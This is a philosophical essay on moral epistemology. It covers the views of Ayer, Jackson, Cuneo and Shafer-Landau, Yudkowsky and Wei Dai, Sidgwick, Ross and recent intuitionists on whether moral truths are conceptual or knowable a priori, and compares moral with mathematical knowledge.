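In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer took up a version of the option that Moore had dismissed, that moral words are in a sense meaningless. Ayer rejected definitions of moral terms for much the same reason as Moore. A person who says that it is sometimes wrong to cause the greatest happiness does not contradict himself, so "right" can't mean "causing the greatest happiness". Nor can it mean "what I approve of", because a man can admit without contradiction that he sometimes approves of bad things. But Ayer also rejected the view that we know moral truths by intuition. What seems certain to one person seems doubtful to another, and there is no test to decide between them. His conclusion depends on the *verification principle*, which is line 1 here:

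1. A sentence states something only if it is analytic or some possible observation would count for or against it.
2. Moral judgements are not analytic, and they are not equivalent to statements of empirical fact.
3. No observation counts for or against them.
4. So moral judgements state nothing, and are neither true nor false.

On this view, "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money". The moral word works like a tone of horror. Ayer distinguishes this from the view that I am *reporting* my disapproval. I can express disapproval of theft without describing my feelings, just as I can show boredom by my tone of voice without asserting that I am bored.

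It follows that if I call thrift a virtue and you call it a vice, we do not contradict each other. Ayer accepted this. He thought that apparent disputes about values are really about facts, such as someone's motives or the likely effects of an act. If we both condemn all acts of a certain kind, I can try to show you that a particular act is one of them. If you know all the facts and have different values, I have no arguments left, and Ayer says people then "resort to mere abuse".

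Line 2 has the same gap as Moore's argument. Ayer shows that some proposed definitions fail, but there could still be conceptual moral truths that are not definitions. Most critics attacked line 1 instead.

The verification principle seems to fail its own test, since it is not true by definition and no experiment could confirm it. Its defenders could treat it as a recommendation about how to use the word "meaningful", but a moralist could then reject it. The principle also proved very hard to formulate. If a statement is meaningful only when observations can prove it conclusively, the laws of nature are meaningless, because nobody can observe, for example, every piece of copper. Ayer therefore required only that a statement, together with some other premises, entail an observation that those premises do not entail alone. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin pointed out that any statement can pass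 this test. For example, "stealing is wrong" and "if stealing is wrong, this page is white" together entail that this page is white, which the second premise does not entail alone. Ayer tightened the test in 1946, but three years later the logician Alonzo Church showed that the new version still let in almost everything.

Part of Ayer's challenge remains as a question about knowledge. If "stealing is wrong" is neither analytic nor open to observation, how does anyone find out whether it is true? Someone who thinks it *is* analytic has a straightforward answer, which is one reason to look for conceptual moral truths.

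### Valid arguments without truth

Ayer's theory has a further problem, which does not depend on the verification principle. Consider this argument:

1. It is wrong to neglect the dog.
2. If it is wrong to neglect the dog, it is wrong to pay your brother to neglect the dog.
3. So it is wrong to pay your brother to neglect the dog.

This argument is obviously valid. But an argument is normally called valid if its conclusion must be true when its premises are, and on Ayer's view none of these lines can be true. Also, on his view, "it is wrong to neglect the dog" expresses disapproval of neglecting the dog in line 1. But someone who sees nothing wrong with neglecting dogs could still accept line 2, so the words can't express disapproval there. If they mean different things in the two lines, the argument is no better than "Sam is at the bank; if Sam is at the bank, he is getting wet", where Sam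 has gone to cash a cheque.

Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem, after Peter Geach, who raised the same difficulty for Hare, and the logician Gottlob Frege, whose work inspired it. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn suggested that line 2 expresses an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. If I accept line 2, I disapprove of condemning neglect while not condemning paying for it. If I accept lines 1 and 2 but not line 3, I have the combination I disapprove of. Critics replied that this makes me a kind of hypocrite, whereas someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument but rejects its conclusion is being illogical.

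The word "not" causes trouble even without "if". There are three places to put it in "Ann thinks that stealing is wrong":

- Ann does *not* think that stealing is wrong. (She does not disapprove of stealing.)
- Ann thinks that *not* stealing is wrong. (She disapproves of not stealing.)
- Ann thinks that stealing is *not* wrong. (?)

"Ann disapproves of stealing" has room for only two of these. We could say that in the last case Ann *tolerates* stealing, but then we have to explain why it is inconsistent to tolerate something and disapprove of it, which is what we wanted the theory to explain. More recent versions give the attitude extra parts to make room for the missing "not", but this makes their account of what ordinary sentences mean much more complicated.

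An expressivist can also say that "it is true that stealing is wrong" means no more than "stealing is wrong", so that moral sentences are true in a thin sense and valid arguments preserve that truth. But the expressivist would still need to explain why accepting the premises commits anyone to the conclusion. The Frege-Geach problem is therefore a good reason to think that moral sentences work like ordinary statements, but it gives no reason to think that any of them are true. An error theorist holds that moral judgements are genuine statements and that all claims that something is wrong are false, and so can accept the argument about your brother as valid and deny line 1.

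### Finding a property by its role

In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson returned to the idea that goodness is complex. He tried to define all the moral terms together, by their connections with one another and with everything else.

Suppose you find forty pages of letters about three people known only as Fox, Badger and Heron. Fox is married to Badger, Heron owes them both money, Badger once broke a leg in Vienna, and there are many more such details. The code names are never defined, but if only one trio of people in the town fits the letters, you can work out who is who.

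For Jackson, common moral opinion is like the letters. It includes views about which acts are wrong (hurting people for fun), about how moral notions are related (if I have a right, you have a duty to respect it), and about how moral judgements affect people (someone who thinks an act is right usually has some motivation to do it). Jackson does not use our present opinions, since some of them are surely mistaken. He uses *mature* common morality, which is what our opinions would become after thorough criticism and debate. The definition then goes as follows:

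1. Write mature common morality as one long statement, M(right, wrong, fair, ...).
2. Replace each moral term with a variable, to get M(x, y, z, ...).
3. Find the properties that jointly satisfy this formula.
4. Rightness is the property that takes the place of x, wrongness the one that takes the place of y, and so on.

The formula in line 2 contains no moral words, so if natural properties satisfy it, we have identified rightness in non-moral terms. Chudnoff explains that, on this kind of view, conceptual truths determine which natural properties the moral properties are, and beliefs about those truths can be justified a priori. Jackson also has a good reply to Moore. The formula is enormous and nobody has finished writing it, so we should expect it to seem an open question whether what satisfies it is right.

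Jackson supports the view with an argument from supervenience. The non-moral description that fits all possible wrong actions, and only those, may be an endless list, but it still picks out a property. Jackson holds that properties that necessarily belong to exactly the same things are one property. Many philosophers doubt this last claim. A closed figure with straight sides has three sides exactly when it has three angles, but having three sides seems to be a different property from having three angles.

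The larger difficulty is that mature common morality depends on what people would agree on after a long debate. This is partly a fact about people, and they might not agree at all. Jackson thinks we expect to converge when we argue about morality, and that if we did not, we would have to say that different groups mean different things by "right". Defining mature morality as the result of debating *well* would not help unless we could say what counts as debating well without assuming which moral views are correct.

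### Moral fixed points

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau (2014) list particular moral claims that they regard as conceptual truths, without relying on a future consensus. They call these claims the *moral fixed points*. One is that it is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for recreation. Another is that it is wrong to break a promise that someone is relying on merely for convenience, which seems to cover leaving the dog to go on holiday. "Wrong" here means that there is something against the act, which other considerations could outweigh. The claims are about beings like us in a world like ours, so they would still be true if promises were pointless among creatures who forgot everything overnight.

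According to *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* (Evers and Streumer, 2016), Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think the moral fixed points are conceptual truths mainly because these claims set the boundaries of morality as a subject. On their view, a code that permitted recreational slaughter would not be a morality at all, not even a mistaken one, just as a game without a king would not be chess. They add that the fixed points are necessary if true and knowable a priori if knowable, and that people are bewildered when someone denies them. Moore's argument against definitions does not apply to the fixed points, because they do not define "wrong".

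Evers and Streumer reply with a comparison. A Christian may think that "God rewards benevolence" sets a boundary in the same way, because a faith without it would not be Christianity. But it cannot be a conceptual truth that God rewards benevolence, since it is not a conceptual truth that God exists. At most, it is a conceptual truth that *if* God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Similarly, the most we can get from the concept of wrongness is this:

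- If anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is wrong.

An error theorist can accept this and still think that nothing is wrong.

Evers and Streumer say that "unmarried men are bachelors" doesn't need an "if" as well, because being a bachelor takes nothing more than being an unmarried man, while being wrong seems to take something more than being a slaughter. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could reply that once there is a recreational slaughter, nothing further has to exist for it to be wrong. But a community could have a rival concept, "wrong-anti". Its members avoid acts that are wrong-anti, blame people who commit them, and regard it as a conceptual truth that it is wrong-anti to *stop* a recreational slaughter. If our concept and some natural facts are enough to make slaughter wrong, their concept and some natural facts should be enough to make rescue wrong-anti. If we say that people should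 use our concept, they can say that people "should-anti" use theirs.

This objection seems to me to defeat the claim that the fixed points prove that anything is wrong, but they can still help define morality. In *How to Define 'Moral Realism'* (2024), Swinburne defines a moral principle partly as one that belongs to a system containing almost all of certain fixed points. This definition determines which systems count as moral without establishing that any of them is true. Because it requires only *almost* all of the fixed points, a system could lack any one of them and still be a morality.

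### Can a concept have authority?

The case of wrong-anti is closely related to an objection that Chudnoff takes from Boghossian. Morality is supposed to have authority over us, in that an act's wrongness is a reason not to do it whether we like it or not. It is hard to see how a moral claim could have this authority if our concepts guarantee that it is true. Concepts can be defective, as Prior's "tonk" was, and we can always ask whether to keep using ours, just as people with a duelling code can ask whether to keep duelling.

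The objection also applies to Jackson. Suppose we discover that a complicated natural property, N, satisfies the formula for rightness. We can agree that "right" refers to N and still ask why we should pursue N. Jackson can point out that, according to the formula, people who judge an act right are usually motivated to do it, but this doesn't explain why they ought to be.

Chudnoff notes that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau set aside whether the fixed points provide "categorical reasons", which apply to people regardless of what they want. They argue that every kind of moral realist has to explain why we should care about morality, so the question is not a special problem for their view. I think they are partly right. If we discovered that wrongness was a real and simple property, as Moore thought, a member of the other community could still ask why it mattered. But Moore did not claim that the property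 came from our way of thinking, and someone who does claim this makes it look as if a different way of thinking would have done just as well.

If understanding a moral claim were enough to justify believing it, we would not expect people who fully understand it to keep disagreeing about it. Chudnoff mentions Timothy Williamson's observation that experts in a subject often dispute claims that are supposed to be obvious to anyone with the concepts. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call people who deny the fixed points "conceptually deficient", but they extend the term to people who understand the concepts and have been misled by a philosophical argument. That concession is sensible, but it means that understanding the concepts does not guarantee getting the answer right.

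### Three people and a pie

Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that morality is logic is a version of the view that moral truths depend on what moral words refer to. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, a 2012 essay on the reasoning forum LessWrong, he imagines three people who come across a pie at the same moment in unclaimed territory. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each would be fair. Xannon thinks a fair division gives equal weight to everyone's ideas of what is fair.

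Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. Nobody baked the pie or found it first, so the usual complications are missing and fairness here is just dividing by the number of people. He describes it as a logical function that we apply to the physical facts (one pie, three people) to get the answer (a third each). Xannon's proposal is circular, because people can't have ideas about what is fair unless "fair" already means something.

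On this account, a dispute about fairness could have three causes. Someone may have made a mistake in applying the function, like an error in long division. Someone may have the facts wrong and think, for example, that there are two pies. Or people may attach different functions to the word "fair", in which case they want different things rather than disagree about fairness.

Yudkowsky extends this from fairness to rightness with an argument about what could change. Atheists often argue that God could not make it good to slaughter babies by commanding it, so goodness does not come from God. Yudkowsky generalises:

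1. No change to the physical state of anything would make it right to slaughter babies.
2. So its wrongness is not a physical matter.
3. So its wrongness is a logical matter.

He adds that the mark of a logical truth is that we can't concretely picture a coherent world in which it is false.

Line 3 does not follow, because a truth can be necessary without being a truth of logic or of concepts, as the water example showed. Being unable to picture an exception does not settle the matter either. Nobody can picture a surface that is red and green all over at once, but "this is red all over and green all over" is not a contradiction in logic, and philosophers have argued for a century about whether it is a conceptual one. Line 1 needs qualifying, because physical changes often do alter what is right. Yudkowsky himself suggests that if there were only enough pie to keep one of the three alive,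 they should draw lots. So the function must stay the same while its results vary with the facts.

But no physical event can change any function, including a duelling code written out in full. People might burn the book or adopt another code, but the original code would still require a man who picks up a glove to fight. Once we settle which function "right" refers to, its answers are as fixed as those of arithmetic. This is a good sense in which morality is logical, but it applies equally to the duelling code.

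Yudkowsky discusses Clippy, an imaginary artificial intelligence that cares only about making paperclips. Clippy evaluates actions by its own function, which is just as much a logical object as ours. Yudkowsky says that doing what is right really is better than making paperclips, because "better" refers to our function, which ranks life and consciousness above paperclips. Clippy does not dispute this, because it isn't calculating what is better.

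This gives Yudkowsky a reply to Boghossian. When I ask whether I should keep using my concept of what I should do, the question already uses that concept, and I have no neutral "should" with which to answer it. The reply works if we only wanted permission to keep our values, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped that Clippy, or the people who condemn things as wrong-anti, were making a mistake. Yudkowsky is closer to Ayer than his talk of logic suggests. Both think that argument can't settle disputes between parties with fundamentally different values, though Yudkowsky insists that what each party says is true or false.

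He also explains why the open question would seem open even if his theory were correct. Suppose someone wrote out the whole function behind your moral feelings. You would not recognise it, because you can't read your own "source code" and your feelings are about things like life and friendship, not functions. So you would still ask whether acts that scored highly were really right.

Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, agrees about the pie but thinks that Yudkowsky tacitly assumes life is better than paperclips. Logic needs axioms, and Pigliucci thinks that human biology supplies them. Yudkowsky could answer that biology explains why we care about this function and not Clippy's, but is no part of what makes slaughter wrong, just as evolution explains why we can count but doesn't make two and three equal five.

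That answer is consistent, but Pigliucci's objection still matters for how we *know* what is right. If the function is implicit in human brains and nobody can write it down, which function it is depends on facts about human beings. Perhaps we can rely on it without studying those facts, just as native speakers can spot an ungrammatical sentence without studying linguistics. But speakers of different dialects give different answers. One commenter on the essay worried that human moral intuitions might differ so much that there is no single function for "we" to refer to.

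### Proofs and the order of arguments

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on the same forum, replied within weeks in *Morality Isn't Logical*. Dai argues that once we have checked a proof in a consistent system, we can stop worrying that somebody will prove the opposite. We have no such assurance about moral arguments, which other moral arguments constantly overturn. Dai also suspects that people might reach quite different conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order, or in a different mood. For all we know, a person thinking about fairness is on a "random walk" from one opinion to the next. Dai grants that we can describe a person's moral thinking as an algorithm and study it logically, but points out that the same is true of literary criticism.

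Pigliucci objects that logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where nobody expects proofs. This is true, but it doesn't deal with the point about order. In probability theory, the order in which you learn two pieces of evidence makes no difference to where you should end up:

Pr(H | a and b) = Pr(H | b and a)

Experiments can investigate whether the order of arguments affects people's considered moral conclusions. If it does, their reasoning falls short of this standard as well.

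In the discussion under Dai's post, Yudkowsky explained that by "logical" he meant that moral discussion narrows down a range of abstract possibilities, as axioms do, instead of locating something in the physical world. He did not claim to have the axioms, and wrote that his own moral arguments mostly appeal to "implicit and hopefully shared reasons-for-action". He claimed only that these reasons have a precise description, and that an idealised version of them would have one too. Dai replied that this claim is too weak if it means that moral thinking follows some algorithm, since all thinking does, and too strong if it means that our reasons amount to a consistent set of axioms, since nobody knows that yet.

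I think Dai has the stronger argument here, and the point about order is a more serious problem for Yudkowsky than it first appears. Yudkowsky compares some moral errors to errors in division, which makes sense only if we are trying to apply a definite function. Suppose that a thoughtful person would reach one stable view of fairness after hearing the arguments in one order, and a different stable view after hearing them in another. If nothing in the person's mind settles which view is mistaken, her word "fair" doesn't refer to a single function, and her claims about fairness may have no definite truth value where the two views differ.

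One of Yudkowsky's defenders compared present-day moralists to the Pythagoreans, who reasoned about numbers without clear definitions and split into camps over whether there are irrational ones. Their confusion did not make arithmetic illogical, and later mathematicians put it in order. Dai answered that he had never said careful moral reasoning was impossible, only that we don't yet know how to do it and might never find out. He added that people looking for the right theory of rational choice can at least expect it to be simple, whereas human values may well be complicated. The Greeks also had a short proof that no fraction multiplied by itself gives two, and people who disliked the conclusion could check every step.

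## Can a moral principle be known by reflection without being proved?

Intuitionists think we can know basic moral principles, such as "promises ought to be kept, other things equal," by thinking about them carefully until we see that they are true. On their view, these principles are a priori but *synthetic* (not analytic), and nobody can prove them from anything more basic. Moral knowledge would then begin much like the Greek proof that no fraction multiplied by itself gives two, which starts from assumptions the Greeks did not prove.

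Claiming to know a moral principle by reflection, without proof, sounds to critics like a refusal to argue. Defenders usually reply that moral knowledge has to start somewhere, and that only intuition could provide that start.

### The regress argument

The British philosopher A. C. Ewing gave a short version of this defence in his *Ethics* (1953). Chudnoff spells it out roughly as follows:

1. If any beliefs are justified, some are justified immediately, without support from other beliefs, and the rest depend on these. *(Disputed)*
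2. Non-moral beliefs are never enough, by themselves, to justify a moral belief. *(Disputed)*
3. So if any moral beliefs are justified, some are justified immediately.
4. Only intuition can justify a moral belief immediately. *(Disputed)*
5. Beliefs justified by intuition are justified a priori. *(Disputed)*
6. So if any moral beliefs are justified, some are justified a priori.

Coherentists reject line 1 because they think beliefs can support one another, as the answers in a crossword do, without any of them serving as a foundation. Reflective equilibrium is the best-known method of this kind in ethics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* reports the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's objection that any coherent set of beliefs conflicts with other sets that are just as coherent.

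Line 2 is the epistemic version of Hume's law, which Sparks and Smithies deny. Line 4 omits perception and emotion, which might justify a moral belief immediately through experience. Ewing asserted without argument that the senses cannot discover ethical facts. He also overlooked a priori justification that doesn't rely on intuition, such as Smithies's reasoning from a supposition.

Ewing did not state line 5, perhaps because it looks true by definition. But a strong chess player can feel at a glance that a move is bad. This feeling is not a sensation, and it concerns something abstract, yet we trust it only because the player has seen thousands of games. If moral intuitions are similar, experience may partly justify them.

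The conclusion is also conditional, so a sceptic can accept the whole argument and still deny that any moral beliefs are justified. Sinnott-Armstrong takes roughly this position. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks people who claim a special faculty for knowing moral truths are being dogmatic, because they insist on their most cherished beliefs to avoid defending them.

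Ewing answered in a 1941 essay that everyone needs intuition, not just moralists. To follow any argument, we have to see that one step supports the next. If we needed a further argument for that each time, we would never reach a conclusion, as in Carroll's story of the tortoise. This is a good reason not to dismiss a belief merely because it rests on intuition, but it gives us no reason to think that moral intuitions are as reliable as logical ones. One of the most important intuitionists thought that most moral intuitions were less reliable.

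### Sidgwick's four tests

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, a book he first published in 1874, lays down four conditions for trusting a proposition that seems self-evident:

- Its terms are clear and precise.
- It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
- It is consistent with everything else we accept as self-evident.
- Other people whose judgement we have no reason to trust less than our own do not deny it.

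The condition about reflection is there because strong feelings and old habits can look like insight. Sidgwick's example is etiquette. Most people can see at a glance what is polite, as clearly as they see what is right, without asking for a further reason. But on reflection they admit that politeness depends on custom. We easily notice similar conventions in the morality of other countries, so Sidgwick thought we should suspect some in our own.

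He concluded that the moral rules of common sense mostly fail. Nearly everyone agrees that promises ought to be kept. But suppose your friend got you to promise by lying about how well the dog behaves, or has died since you promised. Once we make the rule precise enough to cover such cases, people stop agreeing about it. And with all the necessary qualifications, the rule becomes so complicated that it no longer seems self-evident.

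In a later chapter, Sidgwick asks whether any self-evident principles "of real significance" are left. He thought there were a few very abstract ones, which *Sidgwick and Contemporary Utilitarianism* lists as justice, prudence and rational benevolence. Roughly, we should treat similar cases alike, care about our future as much as our present, and count other people's good equally with our own. The book adds the condition that a principle must not be a tautology, because "we ought to do what is right" would easily pass the other four tests without telling us anything.

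It is uncertain how much weight Sidgwick put on these principles. Skelton (2010) explains in *Henry Sidgwick’s Moral Epistemology* that John Rawls read Sidgwick as defending utilitarianism by its fit with common-sense morality, while Peter Singer thinks the defence relies on self-evident propositions. On either reading, Sidgwick had trouble meeting his own standards. His third condition requires self-evident principles to be consistent, but he ended the book unable to reconcile the claims of self-interest with those of benevolence.

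### Ross and the axioms

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross thought the principle about promises could be saved by making it less ambitious. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, calls an act a *prima facie duty* if it has a feature that would make it a duty in the absence of any other morally relevant feature. He suggests the following list, without claiming that it is complete:

- **Fidelity:** keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that we make by entering a conversation.
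- **Reparation:** making up for wrongs we have done.
- **Gratitude:** returning the services that other people have done for us.
- **Justice:** preventing or correcting a distribution of happiness that does not match what people deserve.
- **Beneficence:** improving the condition of others.
- **Self-improvement:** making ourselves more virtuous or intelligent.
- **Non-maleficence:** not harming others, which Ross considers more binding than helping them.

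The duties of fidelity and non-maleficence both count in favour of staying with the dog, but it is less clear that any duty on Ross's list counts in favour of going on holiday. Ross thinks pleasure is good and that we have a prima facie duty to produce what is good, yet he finds that people are not normally aware of a duty to enjoy themselves. He calls the question of whether we have such a duty very difficult.

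Ross can use his list to answer Sidgwick. "The fact that you promised always counts in favour of doing it" is fairly precise, and many people can accept it because it does not say how much a promise counts. Two people can agree that a promise to a dead friend has some weight but disagree about whether it outweighs the needs of the living.

Ross says that these principles are self-evident "just as a mathematical axiom" is, though only to mature people who have thought about them. We find that two matches and two matches make four, then that the same is true of balls on a wire, and eventually we see that it is in the nature of two and two to make four. Similarly, he thinks, we recognize that it is prima facie right to keep particular promises, and then that this is true of promises as such. The examples help us understand the principle, but we do not treat them as a sample to generalize from.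 If you added two matches to two others and counted five, you would assume that you had miscounted. Ross argues that anyone who trusts reason in mathematics has no justification for distrusting it in ethics.

Ross also points out that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever else is true of it, whereas an act that keeps a promise may be wrong because it also does harm. No mathematical object has one feature that tends to make its angles equal and another that tends to make them unequal. We have to weigh an act's features to reach a verdict about it, which Ross compares to judging a poem that is beautiful in some ways and not in others. There is no rule for adding up the qualities, so our verdicts are only probable opinions.

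This bears on whether morality is a logical property of actions. Ross can agree that a complete description of what you did fixes whether it was right. But even someone who had the description and knew every self-evident principle could not *deduce* the answer. In the argument about the dog, the premise that nothing outweighs the promise would always rest on judgement.

Ross's disagreement with Moore raises a more serious problem for both of them. Ross took Moore to hold that we can see directly, without proof, that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. He admitted that this looks self-evident at first, but thought it stops looking so when we consider an example. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone you had promised nothing. Ross thought such a tiny gain could not justify breaking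 the promise. So two careful philosophers who understood each other well disagreed about what was self-evident. Ross could only ask readers who did not share his convictions to "reflect again", and by Sidgwick's fourth test neither he nor Moore was entitled to be certain.

### Understanding, seeming and the synthetic a priori

Recent intuitionists usually claim less certainty than Ross did. They also try to explain what justifies belief in a moral principle, and their answers differ.

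According to Robert Audi, a proposition is self-evident if understanding it adequately is enough to justify believing it. For example, if nobody had ever had a brother or sister, nobody would have a first cousin. You may need to think for a moment to see this, but you do not need to investigate any families. Chudnoff explains that, for Audi, a proposition can be self-evident even if we have no justification for thinking it is. People can therefore doubt a self-evident principle, argue about it, or lose confidence in it because of misleading evidence.

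The account works well for cousins because a first cousin is by definition the child of a parent's brother or sister. No such definition seems to connect promises with what we ought to do. Audi can reply that adequate understanding takes more than knowing what the words mean, and may require much reflection. But he would then need to explain what the reflection adds. If it adds a view about promises that could itself be justified or unjustified, the account still has not answered the question it was supposed to answer.

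Michael Huemer appeals instead to *seemings*. Under his general rule, *phenomenal conservatism*, if something seems true to you, you thereby have justification for believing it, unless something defeats that justification. For example, if it seems to you that the streets are wet, you have some justification for believing that they are, unless you have reason to think your eyes are deceiving you. Huemer applies the same rule to moral principles that seem true when we think about them.

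A seeming differs from a belief, as an example from the philosopher George Bealer shows. It seems natural that for every property there is a set of all the things that have it. Bertrand Russell proved this false by considering the property of being a set that is not a member of itself. A set of all such sets would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. Bealer knows the proof and does not believe the principle, but he reports that the principle still seems true to him. Timothy Williamson says that he cannot find any special experience of this kind when he looks into his own mind. Chudnoff replies that a person who is wrong about what he is looking for can easily fail to find it.

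Paul Boghossian defends the idea that moral knowledge is synthetic a priori by ruling out the alternative. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. We have a priori justification for some basic normative principles.
2. If they were analytic in the relevant sense, understanding them would be enough to justify us in believing them.
3. It is not enough, because we can always ask whether we *ought* to go on using the concepts with which we understand them.
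4. So something else justifies us, and the best candidate is intuition.

On this view, the intuition that everything crimson is red only helps you draw on your understanding of the words, while the intuition that promises ought to be kept is itself your evidence. Chudnoff finds it puzzling that your belief would rest on your understanding in one case and on the intuition in the other, since in both you appear to do the same thing, which is to accept what seems true.

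A moral sceptic would deny line 1, so Boghossian's argument is best seen as an account of what our moral knowledge must be like if we have any. Ewing's argument depends on the same condition.

### The consistent neo-Nazi

Huemer's rule does not restrict what may seem true, or to whom. Williamson uses this to construct an objection:

1. It seems to a certain neo-Nazi that he ought to take part in genocide, and he believes it for that reason.
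2. By phenomenal conservatism, his belief is justified unless something defeats the justification.
3. He is perfectly consistent. None of his other convictions or feelings conflicts with the belief, and his views allow him to discount everyone who tells him he is wrong.
4. So his belief is justified.
5. A person is justified in doing what he justifiably believes he ought to do.
6. So the neo-Nazi is justified in taking part in genocide.

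Huemer could reject line 5. A nurse may have every reason to think that a bottle contains medicine when it contains poison. We can call her belief justified and excuse her for giving the patient the poison without saying that poisoning him was right. But even line 4 is hard to accept, because the nurse was misled about what was in the bottle, whereas the neo-Nazi may know exactly what genocide involves.

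Line 3 of Williamson's argument need only describe a possible person, because phenomenal conservatism is a general rule about justification. A defender could also doubt that line 3 describes anyone real, since actual Nazis relied on many false claims about Jews, which evidence could refute, but that would not defeat the argument.

Chudnoff suggests a reply that focuses on line 1. Nobody can have a visual experience of a round square, and there may be similar limits on what can appear to us in intuition. If a genuine intuition is more than a strong inclination to believe a claim, and has to make us aware of something that makes the claim true, perhaps nobody could have an intuition in favour of genocide. Audi can say something similar, since understanding a false principle could never justify believing it by revealing that it was self-evident.

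According to both replies, the neo-Nazi isn't justified. The drawback is that he mistakenly thinks he has an intuition, or that he understands the principle, and can't detect his mistake by introspection. Presumably we couldn't either if we were in his position. Setiya's view, that justification in ethics favours whoever is right, has the same drawback. Intuitionists apparently have to choose between a kind of justification that the neo-Nazi could have and a kind that people could lack without being able to notice.

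### Crimson things and red books

Williamson also questions whether it matters that moral knowledge is a priori. He asks us to compare two claims:

- All crimson things are red.
- All recent volumes of *Who's Who* are red.

Suppose Norman has never considered whether all crimson things are red, or whether all recent volumes of *Who's Who*, a British reference book, are red. He knows what crimson looks like and has seen several volumes of the book. He imagines a sample of crimson, recognises that it is red, and accepts the first claim. Then he imagines a recent volume, recognises that it is red, and accepts the second. By the usual standards, only his knowledge about crimson is a priori. But his thinking is almost the same in both cases, so Williamson doubts that the two kinds of knowledge differ deeply.

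Chudnoff collects several replies. One is that Norman has to generalise from the volume he imagines to all recent volumes. Boghossian argues that he may do this only if he already has evidence that the publishers keep to one colour, but that he needs no such evidence about crimson. Another reply is that Norman would have to give up his belief about the books if he learnt that his past experiences had been hallucinations. He could still be sure that crimson is a shade of red, even if his experiences of crimson had been hallucinations.

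These replies seem right, and we can apply the hallucination test to moral principles. If you discovered that every broken promise you remembered had happened in a dream, you would have no obvious reason to stop thinking that promises ought to be kept. But if you discovered that you had dreamt every occasion on which a dog seemed to be in pain, you might well lose some confidence that it is wrong to kick dogs. The test therefore divides moral principles in roughly the same way as Väyrynen's distinction between pure and impure ones.

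But passing the test is not a sign that a belief is true, since the neo-Nazi's belief might pass it too. The test also does not rule out other kinds of empirical evidence against an intuition, such as evidence that we would have had the intuition whether or not it was true. Arguments about the evolution of morality try to provide this evidence.

### How far do philosophers agree?

If reflection is a good way of finding moral truths, we might expect professional philosophers to agree more and more. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,785 philosophers to the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Of the 1,719 who answered the question on moral realism, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards realism and 26 per cent favoured anti-realism. About 73 per cent of those who answered a separate question thought that some kind of a priori knowledge exists.

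These majorities give intuitionism less support than they seem to. Many moral realists are naturalists, who may think we discover moral truths empirically. On a more detailed question, 32 per cent favoured naturalist realism and 27 per cent non-naturalism. When PhilPeople asked which general theory of ethics was right, 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics, 32 per cent deontology and 31 per cent consequentialism, with some people choosing more than one.

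The philosophers agreed much more about particular issues. Three quarters thought capital punishment impermissible, and 82 per cent thought abortion permissible in the first three months. A later survey of 364 philosophers, 327 of them ethicists, also found an almost even split over general theories and large majorities on many practical questions.

This fits better with Ross's view that we see what is right in particular cases before we grasp anything general than with the view that people add facts to self-evident principles to reach verdicts. If they did, we would not expect this result, because a verdict would be open to every doubt about the principle and to doubts about the facts as well. The survey also does not include Ross's principles. A consequentialist and a deontologist can agree that you ought to keep your promise to your friend and disagree only about whether the promise matters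 in itself.

However, this kind of agreement is not strong evidence of insight. More than half of the respondents to the 2020 survey worked in the United States, and fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed it. Sidgwick would have warned that people with similar educations might agree about abortion, as they do about table manners, because they were taught similar things.

Disagreement does not refute intuitionism either. On Audi's account, a person may misunderstand a self-evident principle or be misled by a clever argument. A bolder reply is that Sidgwick's fourth condition, that we should suspend judgement whenever our equals disagree with us, fails its own test, since many able philosophers reject it. This reply makes it difficult to use disagreement as a general argument against intuition, but it does not help settle whether Ross or Moore was right.

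### Does mathematics have the same problem?

Ross's comparison suggests that a critic of moral intuition must be prepared to give up mathematics too. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane examines this in detail in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), and argues that the usual reasons for thinking mathematical beliefs are better justified than moral ones fail.

One such reason is that mathematicians can prove theorems. But they prove them from axioms, which they do not prove. We can also deduce that you ought to stay with the dog if we take the principle about promises and a few other premises as axioms. Another reason is that mathematicians agree. They do agree about which theorems follow from the standard axioms, but people who study the axioms have disputed many of them. Some have rejected the axiom of choice, which says that for any collection, however large, of non-empty sets that do not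 overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member from each. A few doubt that infinite sets exist.

The American mathematician Edward Nelson doubted that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and in 2011 he announced a proof that it is inconsistent. Terence Tao found an error within days. Nelson withdrew the proof, though he still doubted that arithmetic is consistent. Wei Dai was therefore right that mathematicians have a way of checking proofs that moral philosophers lack. But mathematicians can't check their axioms this way, and they often argue about them much as moral philosophers argue about principles, by asking whether an axiom seems true and whether its consequences are plausible.

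The arguments so far count equally for or against mathematical and moral knowledge. Clarke-Doane thinks that the two differ when we ask how our beliefs could be reliable. Euclid's parallel postulate, for example, implies that through a point outside a line there is exactly one line that never meets it. Geometers tried to prove it for two thousand years, but in the nineteenth century they discovered consistent geometries in which it fails. Most mathematicians no longer ask which of these geometries is *true*, except as a question about physical space. Each geometry describes its own kind of structure.

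A *pluralist* takes the same view of mathematics in general. On this view, there is a universe of sets in which the axiom of choice holds and another in which it fails, and people who adopt different axioms are describing different things. This would explain why mathematicians are reliable, because any consistent axioms they adopted would have been true of something.

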